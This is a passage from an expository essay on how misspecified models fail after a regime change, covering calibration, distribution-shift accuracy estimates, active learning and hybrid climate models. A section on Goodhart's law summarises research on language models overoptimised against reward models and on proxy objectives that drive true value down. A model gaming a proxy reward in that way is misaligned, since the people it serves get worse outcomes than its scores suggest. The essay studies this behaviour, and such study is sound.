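Overconfidence can arise even when the missing component affects every observation. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) illustrate this with a machine that converts effort x into work y. Without friction, y would equal βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. Friction reduces the output, especially at high effort, so the true relation is

y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

The efficiency here is a physical quantity, the slope of this curve at x = 0, and its true value is 0.65. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the frictionless formula to simulated data from three ranges of effort. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

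| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the truth is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and almost 7 with 91, because the estimate hardly moves while its stated uncertainty shrinks. *Inference for misspecified models* gives the general result. If the hypothesis class does not contain the true distribution, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the member of the class closest to it, and the scatter around that wrong value still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

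The closest value also depends on where the data lie, so the columns converge on different numbers. Between 0 and 4, the best frictionless line is never off by more than about 0.1, so an analyst needs many observations to notice the curvature. At x = 6, the fit to 91 observations from the middle range predicts 3.43 with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the true output is 3.00.

Knowing the true efficiency would not have helped, because a correct parameter improves predictions only if the rest of the formula is correct too. With β = 0.65, the frictionless formula predicts 3.9 at x = 6, which is further from the truth than the biased fit's prediction.

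O'Hagan's other example resembles a regime change more closely. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model assumes exponential cooling, but the real cooling follows a different curve. From 91 observations up to time 1, while the object was still warming, the model predicted a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 for the height. The true peak was 12.2, at time 2.2. Data up to time 4 brought the predicted peak much closer, to 11.9, but fitting the later data distorted the model's parameters. The estimated initial heating rate rose from 10.6 to 12.8, further from the true rate of 10.

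#### Adding a term for what the model lacks

Kennedy and O’Hagan proposed in 2001 that analysts include the model's own error in the equation:

y = βx + δ(x) + noise.

The function δ, called the model discrepancy, has a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over whole curves, here centred on zero. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan applied this approach to the machine, predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more data. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value, although it still missed the true value of 0.65.

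In the model βx + δ(x), any β fits the data equally well if δ makes up the difference. Unlimited data would determine the sum within the observed range, but not how to divide it between the two terms, and would not determine δ beyond that range. More observations between x = 0 and x = 4 did not improve predictions at x = 6. The prediction there was still acceptable because its interval was wide, but further out even a wide interval misses the true value. At x = 60, the true output is 9.75, while the frictionless formula βx gives more than 30 for any plausible β.

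Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they added realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy, δ. O'Hagan's version of this prior requires δ to be zero and flat at x = 0 and to slope downwards at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, as expected of friction. To extrapolate, an analyst also needs to know how δ behaves outside the observed range, which O'Hagan considers a much harder requirement.

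Other statisticians have tried to do without such a prior. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reviews a popular alternative that redefines the "true" parameter as the one that fits best on average. Data identify this value, but it can differ from the physical one, as 0.565 differs from 0.65. Li and Xiong instead separate the error due to a wrong parameter from the error that remains when the parameter is right. They prove that this identifies the parameter under mild conditions, if the analyst fixes the average of the remaining error in advance.

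That proviso affects the estimate of β. For the machine, the average true output between 0 and 4 is 1.149 and the average effort is 2, so β = (1.149 − m)/2, where m is the average remaining error. Li and Xiong suggest setting m to zero when nothing is known about it, which gives 0.575. The correct value of m is −0.151, which gives 0.65. To get this right, an analyst has to know how much friction reduces output on average, which is most of what the frictionless model lacked.

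The same pattern appears in models of blood flow. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) simulated data from a model with one more resistance term than the model it then fitted. As the omitted term grew, the estimate of the main resistance became more biased, and the estimate of the measurement noise rose further above its true value because it absorbed part of the missing component. Adding a discrepancy term restored the correct noise level, and the posteriors again covered the true parameters. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) added such a term in a related test on several simulated patients and also covered the true values, although some intervals were quite wide. Sharing information about the discrepancy across patients reduced the uncertainty by a third for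 one parameter and by almost half for the other.

In all these cases, the missing component left traces in the data. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals, the differences between observations and fitted values, form a smooth pattern as the experimental conditions vary. This advice is sound for the machine, given enough data. But the residuals of the lightly loaded spring are pure noise, so an engineer who follows it would conclude that the straight line needs no discrepancy term.

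### Estimating accuracy without new outcomes

Inputs from the new regime usually arrive before the outcomes. A hospital has its new patients' test results today but may not learn their diagnoses for months. It wants to know right away whether its model still works.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that determining a classifier's accuracy in a new regime is no easier than finding the best classifier for that regime. Suppose an analyst knows the old distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and also the new distribution of inputs. If the classifier can be any function, the analyst can determine its new accuracy only if these facts, together with assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible relation between new inputs and new labels. In that case, the analyst can also work out the best classifier.

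No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues show this by comparing covariate shift with label shift, in which the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. Suppose that half of a hospital's past patients were ill, and that a test was positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A model that predicts illness after a positive test and health after a negative one was right 80% of the time. Then the share of positive tests rises from 60% to 84%. If patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift), accuracy falls to 77%. If illness has become more common but the test responds to it as before (label shift), accuracy rises to 88%. Both shifts produce the same share of positive tests, so the test results alone can't be used to tell which one occurred.

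For covariate shift, Garg and colleagues also require every new input to lie within the range of the old ones, so that an analyst can estimate the new error by reweighting old errors. The spring example does not meet this condition.

Their practical method, average thresholded confidence, finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old examples below the threshold equals the model's old error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new examples below that threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

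The method depends on confidence falling when errors become more common. Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images, perhaps because the predictions of large networks tend to move towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues found. It does not fall on white dogs if the classifier relies on colour. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the model labels every white dog a cat with 0.95 confidence. The method then estimates 100% accuracy on a batch of white dogs, while the true accuracy is zero.

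#### A bound from disagreement

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) aims for a cautious upper bound on a model's error on new inputs rather than an accurate estimate. The method trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If a simple critic can do both, the old data do not rule out that the model is badly wrong on the new inputs.

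For a model h and a critic h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs.

If the critic happened to be the true labelling, each disagreement would be an error of the model. The new error is therefore exactly the old error plus Δ(h, truth). The truth is unknown on the new inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg substitute the critic and obtain

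new error ≤ old error + Δ(h, h′) + a sampling term.

The sampling term is about 0.11 for 1,000 examples from each regime at 99% confidence. Apart from sampling error, the bound's only assumption is that Δ(h, truth) is no larger than Δ(h, h′). This means that, from the old regime to the new one, the model's disagreement with the critic must increase by at least as much as its error does. The critics are linear functions of either the features the model has already learned or the scores it uses to pick a label.

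The experiments covered 11 image datasets with various shifts and training methods. Excluding training methods that deliberately make old and new inputs look alike, the bound based on the model's scores avoided underestimating the error in 99% of cases, compared with only 30% for average thresholded confidence. However, the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the confidence method.

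A missing component can break the assumption in two ways. The first is by being invisible to the model. If roads with and without ambulances produce the same features, and nothing else about the roads has changed, then every critic disagrees with the model equally often on old and new roads. The discrepancy is therefore zero for every critic, so the bound equals the old error plus the sampling term, however many ambulances there are. Rosenfeld and Garg saw a milder version of this problem with training methods that make the two sets of inputs look alike, which they had expected to cause trouble. The bound held in only 75% of cases for these methods.

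The critics may also be too simple. In the earlier example with only "always 0" and "always 1", the discrepancy is again zero. Apart from sampling error, the bound for "always 0" is therefore its old error of 0.01, even though "always 0" is wrong on every new input. A critic that separates the rare region from the rest would correct the bound, but someone has to include that critic in the class.

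Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by arguing that the true labelling is not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. They argue that if every reasonably simple labelling that fits the old data implies a low error on the new data, the error probably is low. This is persuasive for their benchmarks, where the categories mostly keep their meaning while the pictures change. It is less persuasive for a simulator that omits ambulances, because the omission can be invisible in the features even if no one made it maliciously. Without labels from the new regime, an analyst cannot confirm the assumption, which is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error.

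### When optimisation causes the regime change

A regime change can come from outside, but a model can also cause one when people or programs act on its predictions. A search for the highest predicted value tends to lead to unusual inputs, where the old data are least informative.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens when a decision-maker pursues a measurable proxy instead of the true goal. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy value leads to a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

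A proxy can fail outside the observed region in two ways. In model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but the proxy is too simple to capture it. For example, an analyst may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and selection then leads to a region where they are large. In a change in regime, the proxy can be exactly right for the observed region and still be wrong beyond it. For example, an instrument may give readings that are too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

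This division largely matches the earlier one between components that are faint in the old data and those that are absent from it. Someone who knows only that the proxy worked well in the past can't tell which case they will face.

A small calculation shows how the strength of the search matters. Suppose the true value of a machine setting x is 2x − 3·max(0, x−1)², so pushing the machine too hard does damage. A firm has tried only settings up to 1, and its model predicts 2x. It now draws n random settings from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25, so fewer than 2% of them exceed 1, and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

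| Settings compared | Average predicted value of the choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.74 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 4.89 | −1.70 |

With 100 candidates, the chosen setting already exceeds 1 about 84% of the time. A light search improves the outcome, which gives the firm a good reason to search harder, but a heavy search makes it worse than a random choice would. The predicted value keeps rising as the search gets heavier. More measurements at settings up to 1 would not change any row.

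Ordinary noise in the proxy has a milder effect than a missing component. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable. In this case a higher proxy value still means a higher expected goal value, but a missing component can reverse that relation.

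Whether a missing component becomes a blind spot depends on its sign. If the curve bent upwards, the firm would get more than the model predicted. A firm that searches hard is therefore betting on the sign of a term it has never observed.

#### Reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a model is heavily optimised against this proxy for human judgement. Repeated human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements.

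As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the machine's efficiency). The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. When they used reinforcement learning instead, β multiplied d·log d rather than d².

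Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the gold score, so part of the problem behaved like estimation error. The experiment is less informative about a component that is missing altogether, because the gold model defined the truth and the test therefore couldn't measure anything people value that the gold model left out. A language model optimised against the gold model itself could still do badly on those things.

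Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed omissions of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper derives conditions under which optimising the proxy indefinitely makes the true value arbitrarily low.

Suppose, for instance, that two attributes a and b share 10 units of a resource, and that the true value is ln a + ln b but the proxy rewards only a. Starting from a = 2, moving one unit from b to a raises ln a by 0.41 and lowers ln b by only 0.13, so leaving out b seems harmless. The true value rises from 2.77 to a maximum of 3.22 at a = 5, then falls back to 2.77 at a = 8. At a = 9.99 it is −2.30, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero, where the proxy is highest.

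## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

Measured outcomes from the new regime are the most direct remedy for a blind spot, and in the spring example very few are enough. Suppose that old data have fixed the line 2x, that this line keeps its values after the change, and that the hypothesis class contains the term c·max(0, x−1)². Without new outcomes, ridge regression sets c to zero, and the post-shift error is 28.8. Now the engineer hangs a single heavy load x and measures the stretch y. The estimate of c becomes

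ĉ = (y − 2x)/(x − 1)².

The noise has variance 1, so the estimate ĉ has variance 1/(x−1)⁴. The post-shift error is 3.2(ĉ − 3)², so its expected value is 3.2/(x−1)⁴.

| Load tested | Expected post-shift error |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 1.5 | 51.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 |

A measurement at 1.5 is worse than none, because the curved term adds only 0.75 to the stretch there, which is less than the typical noise. A prior for c prevents this. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the same measurement lowers the expected error, averaged over that prior, from 28.8 to 18.4.

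If the engineer fits only straight lines, new measurements remove the selection gap, but the approximation error of 0.8 remains however many are taken. With the right term in the class, one measurement at x = 3 reduces the error more than any number of measurements without that term.

According to the formula, the heaviest load is the best place to measure, but measurements at a single load cannot test whether the term has the right shape. Suppose the true relation were 2x + 6·max(0, x−1). It also gives 18 at x = 3, so the engineer would estimate c = 3, and further measurements at that load would keep giving that estimate. At x = 2 the model would predict 7 instead of 10, and its error over the new regime would be 4.8. It makes sense to take most measurements at the heaviest load and a few in the middle of the new regime.

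A few new outcomes are enough because the old data have already determined everything except c. For classifiers that must choose among several feature maps, *Beyond Discrepancy* bounds the number of new labels needed in terms of the complexity of the collection of maps. Getting the outcomes is often the hardest part, since a load of 3 may ruin the spring and nobody can run a financial crisis as an experiment.

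### Choosing experiments with the wrong model

In active learning, an algorithm selects which inputs to label. A common criterion is expected information gain, which measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's coefficients. The calculation assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true function.

For a straight line, the most informative design puts half the labels at each end of the range. In the new regime, the expected outcomes at the two ends are 2 and 18, so the fit converges on 8x − 6, whose error is 4.8. With labels at random loads, it converges on the best line, 8x − 8, whose error is 0.8. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) defines active learning bias as the expected loss, on naturally occurring inputs, of a model trained on chosen samples, minus that of the best model in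 the class. Here the bias is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, and more labels at the ends do not reduce it. Labels at 1.42 and 2.58, where the best line crosses the true curve, would avoid the bias, but an engineer would need to know the shape of the missing term to find those loads.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* tested the problem by fitting a straight line to y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², with inputs between −4 and 4 and ten chosen labels per run. Over 20 runs, the information-seeking method did worse than random sampling. This agrees with the algebra, which gives an error of about 34 for unlimited labels at the two ends of the range and about 5.7 for unlimited random labels.

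The paper's criterion multiplies the information gain by two factors. One is larger for inputs that make the sample resemble the expected test inputs, and the other is larger where the current fit is far from an estimate of the best function in the class. The full criterion had the lowest error in this experiment, but all the methods did about equally well when the class contained the true function. The full criterion also needs careful tuning, because the researchers' criteria did worse than random sampling when they added a cubic term to the true function and gave little weight to resemblance.

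The theory behind the last factor has a gap. According to a theorem in the paper, wherever the fit is far enough from the best function in the class, the fit's deviation from that function has the same sign as that function's own error. But a large distance does not determine the sign of the deviation. If the truth is 0, the best function predicts 0.1 and the fit predicts −5, the distance is large but the signs are opposite. The criterion may work because it adds labels where the fit is poor. It only improves the choice of function within the class and does not reduce the approximation error.

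### Adding knowledge

A richer class does not reduce the error by itself when all the data come from the old regime, because those data do not determine c. A discrepancy term can widen the stated uncertainty but does not supply the missing curve. Importance weighting and the disagreement-based regression of Amortila and colleagues require some overlap between the regimes, and feature splitting requires a control parameter that has already varied. Without such overlap or variation, an analyst needs knowledge that links the new regime to something the old data determine.

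Rescaling the inputs can provide such a tie. A steel wire under a load of 3 carries the same load per unit of cross-sectional area as a steel wire with a third of the area under a load of 1. If stretch depends only on that ratio, an engineer can learn how thick wires stretch under heavy loads by hanging light loads on thin wires.

The rescaled climate inputs described earlier, such as relative humidity, rest on the same reasoning. Beucler and colleagues found that, with these inputs, a network's error in a warm simulation mostly kept falling as it trained on a cold one. Pre-shift data became useful again because the physical knowledge turned part of the selection gap into error that ordinary training could reduce. The rescaling worked less well between different kinds of planet, and did not fully solve the problem of moving from an aquaplanet, a simulated world covered entirely by ocean,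 to Earth-like simulations.

Conservation laws can leave the missing component undetermined. Suppose a model predicts the heating of two layers of air, and the total must equal a known amount. A process that moves m units of heat from one layer to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the law allows any value of m. Old data in which m was always zero do not determine its value in the new regime. This may be why energy-conserving networks still failed in much warmer climates. Once someone measures the heating of one layer in the new regime, the law gives the heating of the other.

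#### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the equations that scientists trust and learns only the rest. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that hybrid climate models typically keep a physical core for the motion of the air and learn selected processes. The review also notes that researchers working on the ICON-A model had to recalibrate the learned formula together with the existing ones. Errors in the old formulas had probably been offsetting each other.

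There is evidence from hydrology that hybrid models do better after a regime change than both process-based and purely data-driven models (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*). But a low error in the old climate is a weak reason to prefer one reasonable hybrid to another. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* compared the errors of many hybrid models in the original climate and in an unseen warmer one. Almost every model had a higher humidity error in the warmer climate. Across all the models that completed both simulations, error in the original climate accounted for 82% of the variation in temperature error in the warmer climate and 61% of the variation in humidity error. Those figures fell to 40% and 25% without one group of networks that had done worse than linear regression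 in the warmer climate.

*Hybrid Phenology Modeling for Predicting Temperature Effects on Tree Dormancy* (2025) combined biological equations with a learned response to temperature in a model of fruit-tree blossom. A purely learned model overfitted where there were few records, as in South Korea, and the biological models were too rigid where there were many, as in Japan. The hybrid generalised better than either in all the settings tested. But no record included a tree that failed to flower, so the data could not determine how warm a winter would have to be for blossom to fail, and the biological equations would have to supply that threshold.

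#### When the added knowledge is wrong

Suppose the engineer assumes that a spring responds to a push exactly as it responds to a pull, with the sign reversed. If this is true, measurements of heavy pulls also determine the response to heavy pushes. But suppose the metal yields under heavy pulls and follows the line 2x under heavy pushes. The two responses then differ in size by 3(x−1)², while a symmetric model must give them the same size. Its best prediction is halfway between them, with a squared error of 2.25(x−1)⁴ on each side. This error averages 7.2 over loads from 1 to 3, and unlimited measurements of both pushes and pulls would not reduce it. It is an approximation error that the false symmetry adds and the unrestricted class did not have.

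*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves lower bounds of this kind for models with built-in symmetries, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates them. If a classifier must give every input in a set the same label, its error rate on that set is at least the fraction of inputs that don't have the most common label. If a regression model must predict the same value for every input in a set, its error is at least the variance of the true values.

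Handwritten digits illustrate the three cases in the title. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so the symmetry is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so the symmetry is incorrect. An upside-down 4 does not occur in the data, so the paper calls the symmetry extrinsic. Extrinsic symmetries are the troublesome ones in a regime change because they link familiar inputs to inputs nobody has seen. Old data cannot contradict them, so the analyst learns whether they were correct only when the new inputs and their outcomes are observed.

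### Warnings, abstention and fallback

A model that cannot predict well in the new regime might at least detect it. In the spring example, any load above 1 is a warning, though it does not show which way the curve bends.

No test on the inputs alone can detect a change in how familiar inputs relate to outputs. For example, a supplier might switch to softer steel, so that the springs now stretch by 3x under the same light loads. Measuring nine stretches at x = 1 would reveal the change, because their average would typically lie three standard errors from the old prediction. Chen and Xia's measure of concept shift also needs labelled data.

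Theoretical work on warnings has the same limit. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies procedures that may refuse to return a classifier, but only when they detect a shift. When such a procedure does return one, the guarantee on its error depends on the joint-error term λ. A missing component can make λ large, and passing the test then guarantees little about the error. Tests can also be too cautious: *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that a standard test of the inputs may reject over a tiny difference, and develops procedures that must accept inputs moderately close to the expected ones.

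Once outcomes arrive, the residuals can reveal a missing term, but only where it is already active. If the line 2x is known, detecting the curved term at three standard errors takes about 1/(x−1)⁴ measurements at load x, which is 625 at 1.2, 16 at 1.5 and one at 2. An engineer who must move to heavier loads can therefore raise them in steps and check the residuals at each step, although the first steps need the most measurements.

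#### What a fallback costs

After a warning, the model can abstain or hand over to another method. Neither improves the model, so the value of a warning depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose the alternative is a cruder formula with a squared error of 4 at every load, and a detector flags 90% of inputs from the new regime and 5% of those from the old one. If the missed inputs are typical, the average error in the new regime falls from 28.8 to about 6.5, while in the old regime it rises from 0 to 0.2. Using the detector therefore lowers the overall average error if more than about 0.9% of inputs come from the new regime. But if the line 2x still holds in the new regime, the same detector raises the error there from 0 to 3.6.

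*Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) tests a way to limit errors in a physical climate model with learned corrections. The corrections alter the simulated weather, which then produces inputs unlike the training data, and the simulation can drift or crash. A detector trained to recognise familiar inputs switched the correction off whenever the input looked new. Over a simulated year, this version predicted temperature and rainfall better than both the physical model alone and the version that always applied the correction. The detector helped on balance, but a score for the whole simulation does not separate the effects of missed warnings from those of false alarms.

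Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network on simulations from one climate model and used it to represent convection (the rising of warm, moist air) in another. The network also predicts its own error, and when the predicted error is high, the model mixes in a conventional formula from 1989. Several of the mixed versions did better than the conventional formula alone, for example on rainfall statistics, and they ran stably for at least 20 simulated years. The network also ran stably without the formula once the researchers had added noise to its training inputs, so the stability is not evidence for mixing in the formula.

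A network that predicts its own error learns to do so from the same data from the old regime, so in a new regime it can underestimate its error as badly as the straight line's prediction interval did. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate novelty detector might be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but they chose their method because it is simpler to build.

### What to do with the old data

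Once some new outcomes exist, the analyst has to decide whether to keep training on the old ones. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that a few samples from another distribution can help where many do harm. Their simplest example sorts measurements into two groups by a threshold halfway between the group averages. There are 100 samples from the target distribution, and the extra samples come from a distribution shifted by 1.6 units. The standard deviation within each group is 10. With m extra samples, the mean squared error of the threshold is

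100/(100 + m) + (1.6m/(100 + m))².

The first term is variance, which extra samples reduce. The second is squared bias, which they increase.

| Shifted samples added | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.84 |

De Silva and colleagues found the lowest classification error at 28 extra samples. The error barely varies in this example, because the two groups overlap so much that the classifier mislabels about 31% of the target in every row. The pattern also appeared in image classifiers. When a network learned to tell birds from cats using 100 ordinary pictures, adding slightly rotated pictures always helped, while adding pictures turned by 60° or 135° helped in small numbers and did harm in large ones. With more ordinary pictures, the initial benefit shrank or vanished.

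Pretraining, randomly altering the training images and tuning the training settings did not prevent the harm. Weighting shifted and target samples differently did, but this requires knowing which samples are shifted and setting aside some target samples to choose the weight. The shifted samples are often easy to identify after a regime change with a known date, but choosing the weight uses up some of the scarce new outcomes.

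*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach a more encouraging conclusion. Its example is an exam with 90% of its questions on European history and 10% on Chinese history, and a student with 100 hours to study. Suppose the error rate on each topic is one divided by the hours spent on it. Splitting the time 90 to 10, like the exam, gives an error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2%. Splitting it 75 to 25 gives 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%, a fifth less, because the last 15 hours of European history reduce the error less than 15 more hours of Chinese history. The gain depends on how quickly returns diminish. If error falls with the square root of the hours, the best split is about 81 to 19 and lowers the error by only 3%.

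In the exam, studying one topic never damages knowledge of the other, both topics are on the test, and the total budget is fixed. In De Silva and colleagues' example, a single threshold has to serve two distributions that need different thresholds, and the extra samples come from a distribution absent from the test. A shifted mixture can therefore help when the class can represent all its parts at once, but old data become harmful when the class has to compromise.

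Both situations occur with the spring. If the class contains the curved term and the line has not changed, adding old measurements never misleads the engineer. If the class contains only straight lines and the engineer has 100 measurements from the new regime, adding even one old measurement increases the error on average.

Hospitals face this choice when they pool records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used a database of intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals to predict which patients would die. They found that once a hospital had used all its own records, adding another hospital's could raise or lower accuracy. They suggest ranking the candidate hospitals by a measure of how far their data differ from the target hospital's, which takes fewer samples than training a full model on each. Such measures are a rough guide, since De Silva and colleagues found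 that a standard error bound based on the distance between distributions did not capture the initial benefit of shifted samples at all. An analyst who can set aside some new outcomes can check by training one model with the old data and one without, then comparing them on outcomes that neither has used.
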